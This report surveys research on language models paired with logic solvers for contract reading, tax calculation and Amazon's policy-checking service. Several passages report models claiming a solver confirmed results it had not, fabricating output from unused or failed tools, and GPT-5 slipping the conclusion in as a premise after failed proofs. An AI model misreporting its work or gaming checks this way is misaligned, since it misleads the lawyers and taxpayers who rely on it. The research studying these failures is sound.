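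Excluding invalid inputs lowers Qwen's rate to 28.6%. Removing the 15.6% of cases listed as invalid above couldn't lower it that far, so the researchers must have counted invalid inputs differently for this figure.

These rates measure disagreement with Z3, which isn't always an error. If the model left a premise out of its formulas but used it when answering from the passage, Z3 would return "neutral" and the model could correctly answer "entailed". Where the two differed, the model's answer matched the new labels more often than Z3's did, at least if invalid code counts against Z3 and the 74.5% for Claude is right. But the model can give a correct answer and still misreport how it reached it. In these cases the solver didn't confirm the conclusion, and a lawyer who reads that it did will trust the conclusion more than a model's opinion.

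The paper doesn't show that the models had a solver they could run, so it is unclear how much of this is their fault. Without a solver, they couldn't have done what the prompt required, and the honest response would have been to say so.

Other studies show that results depend heavily on the setup. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, examined 13 models that could look up simulated weather, calendar and medical data. The models reported results from a tool they had never used in 0 to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. This happened mainly because the test software let a model request a tool and give its final answer in the same message, which ended the run before the tool could start.

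How a tool reports failure also affects whether models answer honestly. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave models tools that always failed to return a usable value. None of the answers were dishonest when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% were when it reported "ok" and returned something empty, corrupted or out of date. Most of the tools in these studies have little to do with logic, but the same problem occurs with calculations. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes ten answers, all confirmed by two experts, in which a model claimed to have run a computation it hadn't. The search looked only for certain wording, so it may have missed other cases.

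Newer models do this less. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that when a prompt called for a tool the model didn't have, Claude Opus 4.6 avoided inventing a result 26.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 finds that the underlying model is less likely than earlier ones to falsely claim to have completed a task.

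A legal tool can avoid the problem entirely by having ordinary software run the solver and show the user its output, so that no model has to report the result.

### Faults in the formulas and the code

Sometimes Z3 correctly found that a passage entailed or contradicted a statement, but the model missed it when reasoning over the same formulas. Wang and colleagues call this "implicit constraint blindness". It often involved a general rule in an unfamiliar form. For instance, "there is no permitted use that serves another purpose" means "every permitted use serves the stated purpose", but a model may not treat it as a rule about every use. The error was uncommon, with rates from 0.7% for GPT-OSS to 4.4% for Claude.

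The models also wrote faulty solver code. They used one type of object where Z3 expected another, or lost track of which variables a formula covered, and Llama mixed two programming notations. The paper puts Claude's rate of faulty code at roughly 25.5%, but it also gives this figure for Claude's wrong answers with Z3, so it may not be a separate measurement. Faulty code that crashes is easy to notice, and the repair loop fixed all of Claude's.

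Code that runs can still contain premises that aren't in the contract, and the solver can't detect them. In one example, the passage requires either party to return all materials within a certain number of days if the other requests it. The statement to test was that the recipient may keep some information even after the return. The model's translation added permissions, further duties to return material and clauses that survive the end of the agreement, none of which appear in the passage.

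The experiment's design partly caused this, because the translation prompt told the model to write out assumptions from the legal context, while the labels counted only what the passage said. A model that correctly added a standard assumption of contract law could lose a point for it. Wang and colleagues don't separate these cases from assumptions the model made up.

Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming when a model translated logic problems into Lean and proved the conclusions in one pass. They also tested a two-stage version that made invented premises easier to detect. The model first wrote the premises, then had to prove the conclusion without changing them. GPT-5 still added premises in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers classified, it added the conclusion as a premise. This tended to happen after a proof attempt had failed. Comparing the files from the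 two stages exposed every added premise.

DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever changed the premises in the second stage, but its mistakes in the first stage were harder to find. In one problem, the premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question was whether it won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it already said "at the last summer Olympics", which made the proof trivial. The two files matched, and the language model that Kim and colleagues used as a judge missed the change. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, couldn't complete the proof, and added the conclusion as a premise, although it then answered "uncertain".

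The missing premise in that problem is true, and most readers would supply it without noticing, much as they would assume that an NDA states the purpose of the disclosure. In a shorter version of *Know Your Limits*, the researchers say the main difficulty is the lack of a clear boundary between a valid inference and an unjustified assumption, rather than hallucination.

### Which standard a lawyer needs

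A model's score depends on which side of that boundary the labels fall. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) gives an example from ContractNLI, a clause that forbids any use of the information without the buyers' written consent. Under the original label, this clause entails the statement about limited use from the worked example. A small model, Qwen-3.5-4B, answered "entailment" under one test condition and "not mentioned" under another. The second answer counted as a mistake, but under strict logic it was correct, because the buyers could consent to a purpose that the agreement doesn't state.

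Lawyers need legal interpretation at some times and formal logic at others. Wang and Gilpin describe the two as different modes of reasoning, each with its own kind of correctness, and they don't regard the original labels as errors.

Strict entailment is more useful before anyone signs, because both parties can still write their assumptions into the contract instead of relying on them. If the solver returns "neutral" for a protection that the client wants, the drafter can often fix the gap with one sentence, such as a statement of the disclosure's purpose.

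Once there is a dispute, the text is fixed, and what matters is how a court will probably read it. Courts apply background rules to contracts. For example, Wang and colleagues mention that people normally understand contractual duties to exclude illegal acts, even if the contract doesn't say so. A lawyer who accepted only strict entailments would have to reject many conclusions that no court would question. The strict result is still useful because it shows which assumptions the other side could attack. Wang and Gilpin propose that the solver find the smallest set of extra premises that would settle the question, so that a lawyer can decide whether the law or the context supplies them.

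The two kinds of error also have different consequences. If a tool wrongly labels a protection as entailed, the client may sign without it, and nobody has a reason to look again. If it wrongly returns "neutral", a lawyer spends time on a point that was already clear. The second error is usually less harmful, but Z3 made it in 21.5% of all cases with DeepSeek's translations, so a lawyer would do about one needless check for every five statements.

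## Tax calculated from statutes

Even trained annotators disagreed on about a fifth of the contract labels, so whether a model has misread a contract is often debatable. Tax answers are easier to score because many questions have a single answer in dollars that an ordinary program can compute. Much of the research uses one dataset, the Statutory Reasoning Assessment (SARA), which Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme introduced in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (2020).

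### A small tax code with exact answers

SARA consists of nine sections of the US tax code and 376 short invented cases. The sections cover tax rates, marital status, dependents, deductions, exemptions and employment. Holzenberger and colleagues removed specialized provisions, such as those on employing sailors, and made sure that the sections refer only to each other. In 276 cases, the question is whether a statement follows from the law and the facts. In the other 100, the question is how much tax someone owes.

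The arithmetic is mostly simple. One rule sets the tax on taxable incomes between $22,100 and $53,500 at $3,315 plus 28% of the excess over $22,100, so a person with a taxable income of $30,000 owes $5,527. It is harder to work out which rate schedule applies and how much of the income is taxable. Both depend on facts such as whether the person is married, who counts as a dependent and which deductions are available. Fifty of the provisions also contain an exception or replace a term in another rule.

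Holzenberger and colleagues also translated every section and case by hand into Prolog, a programming language in which the user states facts and rules and asks a question. They represented a marriage, for example, as separate facts stating that it exists, that Alice and Bob are the spouses, and that it began on January 24, 1993.

The query `tax(alice,2017,Amount)` then returns Alice's tax for 2017. The handwritten program answered all 376 cases correctly, so every case has an answer that follows from the rules, and vagueness in the law can't explain a model's errors. But experts had to write the program, and its creators warn that "small mistakes can lead to catastrophic failure".

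The real tax code is sometimes inconsistent. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025) formalizes a known conflict in Section 121, which exempts part of the profit from selling a home. In the paper's example, a husband has lived in his house since 1996, his wife moves in when they marry in January 1999, and they sell it a year later because her place of work has changed. On one reading they can exclude up to $500,000, and on another up to $375,000. If their profit were $450,000, they would owe no tax on it under the first reading and tax on $75,000 under the second. An IRS regulation has since settled on the lower limit, but nobody could have derived that choice from the statute alone. SARA leaves out such conflicts, so it tests only how well a model applies clear rules.

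### What a wrong answer costs

Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, tested models on the 100 cases that ask for an amount. An answer counted as right only if it matched the correct tax to the nearest dollar. They compared three methods:

1. Direct answer: the model reads the statutes and the case and calculates the tax itself.
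2. Full translation: the model translates the relevant statutes and the facts into Prolog, and the Prolog program calculates the tax. If the program crashes, returns something other than an amount or runs for more than ten seconds, the system refuses to answer.
3. Translation with expert-written statutes: the model translates only the facts, and the program uses the handwritten Prolog version of the statutes. The model also sees the five most similar cases with their expert translations.

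The researchers also estimated what each method's mistakes would cost if the provider had to pay for them. Overpaid tax costs its full amount. Underpaid tax costs 20% of the shortfall, based on a real penalty, but only if the shortfall exceeds both $5,000 and 10% of the tax owed. A refusal costs $270, which is what the IRS says the average American spends on filing a return.

Suppose the correct tax is $20,000. An answer of $22,000 costs $2,000, an answer of $12,000 costs $1,600 (20% of $8,000), and an answer of $16,000 costs nothing. Refusing to answer costs $270, much less than a large mistake but more than a small underpayment. A system could exploit this by subtracting a few thousand dollars from every doubtful answer, although a real taxpayer would still owe the unpaid tax.

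The table shows the number of right, wrong and refused answers out of 100, with the average cost per case in brackets.

| Model | Direct answer | Full translation | Expert-written statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 56 / 44 / 0 ($6,432) | 75 / 15 / 10 ($47) | 81 / 13 / 6 ($60) |
| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 / 0 ($299) | 53 / 13 / 34 ($123) | 86 / 9 / 5 ($16) |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 52 / 0 ($533) | 39 / 31 / 30 ($229) | 87 / 8 / 5 ($248) |
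| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 / 26 / 0 ($304) | 38 / 10 / 52 ($250) | 40 / 16 / 44 ($379) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22 / 78 / 0 ($739) | 11 / 43 / 46 ($2,099) | 78 / 18 / 4 ($469) |
| Llama 70B trained on R1's reasoning | 43 / 57 / 0 ($1,257) | 2 / 1 / 97 ($266) | 29 / 57 / 14 ($6,328) |

A system that refused every case would cost $270 per case, so any method that costs more is worse than sending everyone to a professional.

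With full translation into Prolog, o3 gave 15 wrong answers, compared with 44 when it answered directly. The errors were also far smaller, costing about $136 each on average, compared with about $14,600 for direct answers. The $136 figure excludes ten refusals, which account for $27 of the $47 overall average with Prolog.

o3 was the only one of the nine models that got more cases right with full translation than by answering directly. GPT-5 fell from 76 right answers to 53, and DeepSeek-R1 from 74 to 38. Their costs still fell, because many of their wrong answers became refusals, but DeepSeek-V3's cost rose. The smaller Llama model almost never wrote a program that ran.

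These averages depend heavily on a few cases, since the correct amounts in SARA range from $0 to more than $2.2 million. With full translation, an ordinary version of Llama 70B had an average cost of $252,028, or about $25 million over the 100 cases, and the margin of error was larger than the average. GPT-5's apparent improvement from $299 to $123 could be due to chance, because the uncertainty for its direct answers is $288 either way, but the difference for o3 is much too large to be explained by chance.

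### Asking twice, and using expert translations

Since a faulty translation can still run, Jurayj and colleagues also tried accepting an answer only when two attempts by the same model agreed. When GPT-5 answered directly, this reduced its wrong answers from 24 to 9 and its right answers only from 76 to 73, so 9 of the 82 accepted answers were still wrong.

A second attempt doesn't always lower the average cost. With full translation, it reduced o3's wrong answers from 15 to 9 but raised its refusals from 10 to 26. Because o3's mistakes were already small, the average cost rose from $47 to $78.

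The expert-written statutes helped most with models that don't reason at length before answering. GPT-4.1 went from 48 right answers to 87, and DeepSeek-V3 from 22 to 78. DeepSeek-R1, which does reason at length, got far fewer right with these statutes than when it answered directly. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that training in step-by-step reasoning may interfere with the simpler task of copying a translation pattern.

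GPT-4.1 got one more case right than GPT-5 with this method, but its average cost was about 16 times as high. Its eight wrong answers cost about $2,900 each, compared with about $25 each for GPT-5's nine. The paper's discussion attributes GPT-5's cost of $15.78, the lowest in the study, to accepting only answers on which two attempts agreed. But according to the paper's table, that figure is for a single attempt, and requiring agreement raised the cost to $29.28. The system gave no wrong answers when it compared GPT-4.1's direct answer with its answer using the expert-written statutes and refused any case where the two differed. But it refused 53 of the 100 cases, which made the average cost $143.

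These figures leave out the cost of writing and maintaining the expert translations. They are also based on the assumption that a refused client gets a correct answer for $270, although people make mistakes too. *IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers provided wrong answers* (Cohn, 2026) reports that staff at IRS help centers gave incorrect advice in nearly half of inspectors' visits. Paid preparers may make fewer mistakes, but a refusal probably still costs more than $270.

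### Where the translations go wrong

Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) examined errors in full translation more closely in *DeonticBench*. They selected 35 of SARA's hardest tax calculations, on which o3 had the best result, 44.4%. For the cases where GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 had failed on every attempt, they compared the models' programs with correct ones.

When the models had no examples to follow, 52% of the errors came from applying the right rule to the wrong facts, such as the wrong filing status or the wrong dependents. Another 35% came from using the wrong rule. The other 13% were numerical, such as a miscalculated phase-out, in which a tax benefit shrinks as income rises. As with the contracts, the solver can't detect such errors.

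An advantage of Prolog is that an accountant can find mistakes by reading the program that produced the answer. When a model answers directly, its written explanation may not describe how it reached the answer.

### Missing and contradictory facts

SARA's cases give the facts clearly, but real clients forget things and contradict themselves. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving Versus Verifying*, tested six models on 91 of the SARA calculations and on two kinds of flawed input. In 78 cases they removed a necessary number, such as the taxpayer's income. In 108 cases they added a sentence that contradicted a fact about marriage, filing status or dependents. They prompted the models to answer with the tax in dollars, or "null" if the facts didn't determine it.

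In one case, Alice earned $39,212 in 2017, her husband Bob earned nothing, and they filed separately. GPT-5 mini correctly calculated Alice's tax as $6,621. When the researchers removed her income amount, the model declined to answer. When they added "Alice and Bob file jointly in 2017" but kept the statement that they filed separately, it again answered $6,621.

The conflict matters because a joint return has wider tax bands and a larger standard deduction. Applying the rates gives about $4,382 for a joint return. If the couple filed jointly, GPT-5 mini's answer would make them overpay by $2,239. Under the cost rule of Jurayj and colleagues, that error costs more than eight times as much as refusing to answer.

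Four of the six models were accurate on the undamaged cases, and their results followed much the same pattern as the example:

| Model | Abstained when a fact was missing | Abstained on a contradiction | Gave the original answer despite the contradiction | Flagged the contradiction when asked to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 64.5% | 1.2% | 74.7% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 27.4% | 14.8% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
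| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.3% | 4.6% | 76.2% | 79.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.5% | 0.0% | 67.6% | 83.0% |

Three of the four models usually abstained when a number was missing. Qwen3.7-Plus abstained only about a quarter of the time and answered $0 nearly half the time, which a payroll or filing program would treat as a real result. When a contradiction was added to a case, all four usually returned the answer to the original case with no warning.

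For the last column, Sadowski and Chudziak gave the same model the same input but asked only whether the facts were sufficient and consistent. GPT-5 mini then flagged that Alice and Bob couldn't file both jointly and separately. The researchers don't know why models miss these conflicts while calculating. They suggest that a missing number may leave a gap in the calculation, whereas with contradictory facts the model can pick one and complete every step. The type of fact may also matter, since they removed only numbers and contradicted only facts such as filing status.

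#### An extra check before answering

Sadowski and Chudziak turned this second question into a check. The model solves the case in one call and checks the input for contradictions in another. If it reports one, the system withholds the answer. This raised the abstention rate on contradictory inputs to between 77% and 83% for the four accurate models, and to 71% and 78% for the other two, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

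The check sometimes rejects a sound case. With GPT-5 mini, it flagged 5.5% of sound cases and lowered accuracy by 5.1 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 4.0 points for Kimi K2.5 and by 0.4 or less for the other four models. At $270 per refusal, GPT-5 mini's false alarms would add about $15 to the average cost of a sound case. Whether the check is worth that cost depends on how often clients contradict themselves, which the study doesn't measure.

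Because the same model does both jobs, it may overlook the same conflict twice. With the check in place, the accurate models still gave the original answer for 11–15% of the contradictory inputs. They caught at least 95% of the conflicts over filing status but only 30–59% of those over dependents. Some of the misses over dependents are defensible, because "Alice has a child" and "Alice has no dependents" can both be true. A child counts as a dependent only if the child meets tests of age, residence and support.

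Asking the model to solve the case again was much less effective. Sadowski and Chudziak found that each accurate model's three attempts disagreed on only 11–35% of the contradictory inputs. Repeated attempts miss a conflict if the model resolves it the same way every time. Most of the models ran at a setting that reduces random variation, so more varied attempts might have revealed more conflicts.

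The verifier can't replace a general review of the file. Across the six models, it reported a missing fact in 80% of the undamaged cases, often because the description omitted something a strict reader might want, such as the taxpayer's age or itemized deductions. The check therefore uses only the "contradiction" label.

The study also scored answers leniently, counting any within 10% of the correct tax as right. For Alice, that would include anything from about $5,959 to $7,283. GPT-5 mini scored 96.7% by this standard but 87.9% when answers had to be within 1%. *TaxCalcBench* (2025), a benchmark from the company Column Tax, points out that real tax calculation doesn't allow even a $5 error.

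### Reasoning or recalling the benchmark

Memorization is another possible reason why models gave the original answer to a contradictory case, since they may have seen SARA during training. The cases with missing facts count against this as the main explanation. A model relying on memory should often have given the original answer there too, but none of the six did so more than 1.3% of the time.

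Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators*, tested for such contamination directly. They gave models a multiple-choice quiz with an original SARA text, three reworded versions and "none of the above", and asked which one was in the dataset. Because models tend to favor certain positions in a list, the researchers first ran the quiz with only reworded versions, then put the original in positions the model rarely chose. They also corrected the scores for chance. If a model picks a position 10% of the time anyway, and 91% of the time when the original is there, its score is (0.91 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 90%.

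Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90%, GPT-5.2 between 64% and 73% depending on its reasoning setting, and GPT-4o between 25% and 29%. Models with higher scores tended to do better on SARA's yes-or-no questions. But newer models are generally more capable and are also more likely to have been trained on the dataset, so this correlation doesn't show that memory caused the better results.

Kordjamshidi and colleagues then altered amounts and dates in the statutes, changed the amounts in the cases by up to 30%, or did both, and used the Prolog program to calculate the new answers. A model that had only memorized the old answers would fail. Averaged over their 12 models, the accuracy of direct answers on tax calculations fell from 58% to 50% when both the statutes and the cases had changed. When the models translated the facts and Prolog applied the expert-written rules, accuracy fell only from 83%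 to 80%.

Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that contamination substantially inflates the models' results. Their figures for tax calculations support a weaker conclusion, because the models that recognized the dataset best didn't lose the most accuracy when the calculations were altered. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 81% to 73%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the second-highest score on the quiz, fell from 73% to 71%. GPT-5.1 recognized far less of the dataset but fell from 82% to 66%. The strongest models still got most of the altered calculations right, so they must have been applying the rules they were given at least part of the time.

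The evidence for memorization is stronger on yes-or-no questions that involve amounts. On new questions of this type, GPT-5.2 fell from 96% to 70% and Gemini 3 Pro from 99% to 75%, while GPT-4.1, which had a low contamination score, rose from 80% to 84%. But the new questions may just be harder, because their false statements give an amount only 1–5% away from the correct one.

Prolog's results were stable partly because the researchers updated the numbers in the program themselves, so the models never had to read the new statute. A tax firm would also have to update the program whenever the law changed. Prolog did worse than direct answers on the yes-or-no questions that needed no calculation, averaging 79% compared with 89%.

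Models can easily memorize SARA because it is a fixed, public set of a few hundred cases. *OpenExempt* (2026) presents a framework that generates new legal test cases on demand to avoid this problem.

### Complete tax returns

A full tax return is a harder test than a SARA case. In July 2025, the best models in *TaxCalcBench* calculated fewer than a third of its simplified federal returns correctly, even with all the necessary information. They used the wrong tax tables, made arithmetic errors and misjudged who was eligible for a benefit.

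Newer models do much better. *TaxLab*, a benchmark from Columbia University's DAPLab, has 55 invented taxpayers for the 2025 tax year and 3,142 rules. An accountant checked each rule against an official source. The model fills in the forms and must ask a simulated taxpayer the right questions to get some of the facts. Claude Opus 5.5 got every key field right in 64.0% of its returns, the highest share of the nine models tested. Claude Fable 5.1 reached the correct final outcome most often, in 81.8% of its returns.

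Since no model got more than 64.0% of its returns completely right, at least 17.8% of Fable 5.1's returns had the correct final outcome but an error in at least one key field. Comparing only the final tax would miss those errors. *TaxLab* traces each field to the rules behind it, which also shows where mistakes cluster. For example, Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical and dental expenses was 5.2 times its average.

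The IRS's preliminary guidelines now call on tax firms to exercise due diligence on what AI produces, which includes looking for such errors (Gaetano, *IRS rolls out AI guidelines for tax pros*, 2026). The medical bills are a good place to start when reviewing Opus 5.5's returns.

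## Amazon's logic checks on policy documents

In the tax experiments, rules that experts had translated by hand made most models more accurate. Amazon sells a service, Automated Reasoning checks, that uses a language model to do this translation. It screens chatbots that run on Bedrock, Amazon's platform for language models, by testing their answers against a document that the customer supplies, such as a refund policy or a staff handbook.

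In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), Amazon Web Services (AWS), the division that sells the product, promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow the customer's rules. AWS advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy" in its launch post.

The best evidence on these claims also comes from Amazon. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) described the system in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, and a later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, reports new tests. All but one of the researchers are affiliated with AWS, and their test set isn't public.

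### From a leave policy to a verdict

Suppose a staff handbook says that employees need at least a year of service for parental leave and must submit form HR-101. A language model turns this into variables and rules:

```
1.  if leave then tenure_months >= 12
2.  if leave then form_submitted
3.  if tenure_months >= 12 and form_submitted then leave
```

The first two rules come from the handbook. The third adds the assumption that nothing else is required. Most readers would make that assumption, and without it the solver could never confirm that anyone qualifies.

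A person can then review the rules, although the service doesn't require it. Software flags unused variables and contradictory rules, and displays each rule in English using fixed templates, so that a model can't introduce errors into the wording. The reviewer can also write test questions with the expected verdicts, or judge situations that the solver generates from the rules. Reviewing the leave policy takes minutes, but a 274-page document that An and colleagues tried produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables.

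Suppose an employee writes, "I've worked here for two years. Can I take parental leave?" and the chatbot answers yes. Language models translate this exchange into a premise, `tenure_months = 24`, and a conclusion, `leave`. The solver finds that the conclusion is true if the employee has submitted the form and false if they haven't, so it returns "satisfiable" along with both scenarios. If the chatbot changes its answer to "Yes, if you have submitted form HR-101", that condition becomes a premise and the verdict becomes "valid".

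There are seven possible verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The answer follows from the rules and the stated facts | "Yes", to someone with 18 months' service who has submitted the form |
| Invalid | The answer contradicts them | "Yes", to someone with three months' service |
| Satisfiable | The answer could be true or false | "Yes", to someone with two years' service who doesn't mention the form |
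| Impossible | The stated facts contradict the rules, or the rules contradict each other | A user who writes, "I qualified after three months" |
| Translation ambiguous | The models' translations don't agree | "Can they take leave?", with no sign of who "they" are |
| No translations | The text doesn't match any of the policy's variables | A question about the weather |
| Too complex | The text exceeds the size limit | An answer with hundreds of linked claims |

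The service tests for "impossible" before "valid", because contradictory premises would let the solver certify any answer at all.

The solver is most useful when rules interact. An and colleagues give the example of a park that charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and tax adds 10%, so a senior pays $35.75. A chatbot tells a senior with $35.40 that this isn't enough, and both Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 accepted that answer as valid. But the park also sells credit at 60 cents on the dollar. Using credit cuts the discount to 25%, which raises the fee before tax to about $38.13. A senior who covers $15 of that with credit bought for $9 pays $35.34 in total, including tax. The solver found this combination and returned "satisfiable".

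### What the 99% measures

An and colleagues tested the service on 563 question-and-answer pairs about 59 documents, running each pair three times. About two thirds of the answers were valid. The researchers made most of the invalid ones by altering valid answers, for instance by removing a necessary condition. Nobody had reviewed the rules that the service generated for these documents.

At its strictest setting, the service approved answers in 179 of 1,689 decisions, and 10 of these approvals were wrong. Its precision, the share of approved answers that were valid, was therefore 169/179, or 94.4%, so about one approval in 18 was wrong. The researchers report a "soundness" of 99.4%, which is 1 − 10/1,689, the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals. Soundness is easy to mistake for precision, and the November 2025 version of the paper describes it in words as if it were precision.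 In that version, soundness was 99.2% and precision was 92.6%.

The service also failed to confirm 85% of the valid answers. This helps its soundness score, since a system that never approved anything would score 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that abstaining raises the score, but they chose this measure because their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any one request is to lead to a wrong approval. An employee who sees the word "valid" instead needs to know the precision, which is the share of "valid" verdicts that are correct.

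The service's accuracy in the usual sense, the share of answers it correctly classified as valid or not valid, was 42.4%. Of the paper's measures, only soundness comes close to the 99% that Amazon advertises. The AWS technical documentation page *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningValidFinding* goes further, describing the claims in a valid finding as "definitively true".

Precision would also change with how often the chatbot gave valid answers. At the same error rates, it would fall to about 89% if only half the answers were valid and rise to about 99% if nine in ten were.

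An and colleagues compared the service with language models that read the document and judged the answer directly:

| Method | Valid answers approved, of 1,131 | Other answers approved, of 558 | Precision | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 94.4% | 99.4% |
| Amazon's service, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 93.2% | 99.2% |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 317 | 27 | 92.2% | 98.4% |
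| Model as judge, three verdicts agree | 366 | 30 | 92.4% | 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 92.7% | 97.1% |

The single judge in the last row was almost as precise as Amazon's service and approved nearly four times as many valid answers. Randomly discarding four in five of the judge's approvals would leave about 124 right and 10 wrong, which also gives a soundness of 99.4%. Amazon's service approved 169 valid answers with the same number of mistakes, so the logic helps, but much less than one might infer from the headline figure. The service also provides the formulas and rules behind each approval, which an auditor can recheck.

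Amazon says the low approval rate can be handled by sending rejected answers back to the chatbot for revision, or to a person. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers marked valid from 9% to 46%. The service itself judged the answers, so some of the gain could come from answers that pass its check without being more correct. In a separate test of 14 unanswerable questions, with up to ten rounds of revision, the service approved an answer to one, while the methods that used a model as judge approved answers to between 9 and 14.

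### Reviewing an airline's rules

An and colleagues also had people correct the rules for Ryanair's refund policy, which took several hours. The policy begins by refusing refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and lists exceptions later. The model had translated the refusal as a rule without exceptions. When a test question mentioned a passenger who had been refused boarding, the service returned "impossible" and identified the two rules that clashed.

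Other problems were in the policy itself. It offers a refund if departure is delayed by at least five hours, but doesn't make clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight can still claim one. A solver can't settle that, and a model's answer would only be a guess, so somebody at the airline has to decide.

On 62 test questions, the review raised the number of valid answers approved from 11 of 44 to 20 of 44, and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. Soundness was therefore 100%, but on very little data. Even if one approval in seven were wrong in the long run, 20 correct approvals in a row would still occur about 5% of the time. The reviewers had also used some of the questions while correcting the rules, and had held back only about a third of them.

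### Comparing several translations

The service's main defense against bad translations is to have three models translate each exchange separately. A solver then checks whether each translation implies the others' claims, so differences in wording don't matter. By default all three must agree; otherwise the verdict is "translation ambiguous".

Suppose an employee writes, "I've been here a year, including three months of unpaid leave." One model might translate this as `tenure_months = 12` and another as `tenure_months = 9`. The disagreement shows that the handbook doesn't say whether unpaid leave counts toward tenure. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls the description of each variable the most important factor in translation accuracy. Its sample description for a tenure variable, "Number of months the employee has worked", doesn't settle the question either.

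As the table shows, requiring three matching translations instead of one cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but also cut correct approvals from 317 to 169. It also needs three model calls, and a check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average. It can't catch a mistake that all three models make. It also covers only the conversation, so if the policy's rules are wrong, three perfect translations of the answer will lead to the same wrong verdict.

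### Translating the rules back

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tests a check on the rules themselves, using 227 from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A model translates a rule into logic, the logic back into English, and that English into logic again, without seeing the original. A solver then looks for a situation in which one of the two formulas is true and the other false. If there is none, the formulas are equivalent and the rule passes.

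Between 45% and 67% of the rules passed at first, depending on the model and the body of law. When a rule failed, a model looked for the faulty step and repaired it, for up to three rounds. This raised the pass rate to between 79% and 86%. GPT-5.2 was poor at finding the faulty step, and identified the first translation as the fault almost every time. When Claude Opus 4.6 diagnosed the failures instead, GPT-5.2's pass rate reached 91% on traffic law and 95% on wildlife law.

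A higher pass rate doesn't necessarily mean better translations, because the repairs are meant only to make the two formulas match. One of the researchers therefore compared 25 of Claude's formulas with the original rules, without knowing which had passed. One of the 14 that had passed had a detail wrong, as did three of the 11 that had failed. This difference is in the expected direction, but chance alone would produce one at least this large about a fifth of the time. Most of the failed formulas were also fine, so a failure is a reason to review a rule rather than discard it.

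The method can miss an error made in the first translation. Suppose that translation leaves the form out of the leave policy. The logic then translates back as "Employees qualify for parental leave after a year of service", and the new formula leaves out the form too. The two formulas match, so the rule passes despite the error, much as a verifier accepts code that meets a weak specification. The check probably works as well as it does because rules that are hard to translate tend to cause trouble at every step.

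Comparing the English versions would reveal the missing form. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) compares the texts clause by clause in both directions, which a lawyer could also do without reading any logic. The paper also warns that a successful round trip isn't always good evidence that the first translation was correct.

### Finding the assumption that matters

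When claims are inconsistent, a solver can narrow down the cause. *VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026), from a team mostly at AWS, uses this ability to correct a model's answers. The system splits an answer into claims, sends the precise ones to a solver and leaves vague ones to a panel of models. If the claims conflict, it looks for a minimal correction subset, meaning a set of claims whose removal restores consistency and that includes no claim unnecessarily.

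Suppose a chatbot claims that an employee has three months' service, has submitted the form and qualifies for leave, and that these claims together contradict the policy. Removing the claim about the form leaves the contradiction in place, but removing either of the other two resolves it. The solver has narrowed the error to those two claims, though it can't determine which is false.

On logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, the open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 87.8% by reasoning alone, 91.7% with the full system, and 83.0% with the system but without these subsets. The full system therefore added about four points, but the system without the subsets did worse than the model alone. Across six test sets, the subsets added about five points on average.

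Lawyers more often need the reverse, the smallest set of assumptions that would turn "satisfiable" into "valid". Wang and colleagues have proposed a way to find this set but have not tested it. For the employee with two years' service, one could start by assuming that they have submitted the form, work full-time and have finished probation. The conclusion follows from all three assumptions together. The solver then removes them one at a time and puts back any that the conclusion needs. Only the form remains, so the personnel department would need to check whether this employee has submitted form HR-101.

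Someone still has to supply the candidate assumptions, and the solver can't find one that isn't among them. *VeriCoT* (2025) uses a language model to propose the missing premises, and acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee they are correct.

### What the service doesn't check

The service checks answers against the customer's policy, not the law. If a statute gave employees parental leave from their first day, the handbook's one-year rule would be unlawful, but the solver would still mark an answer as valid if it denied leave to an employee with three months' service.

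The rules may also be incomplete or out of date. A union agreement might waive the form, but the solver can't account for that if nobody uploaded the agreement. If the company shortens the waiting period to six months and nobody updates the rules, the service will keep enforcing the old twelve-month period.

The solver takes the user's statements as true because they are its premises. Someone who claims 18 months' service gets the answer for 18 months. The employer's personnel records could show whether the claim is correct, but a chatbot that answers from the handbook alone doesn't consult them.

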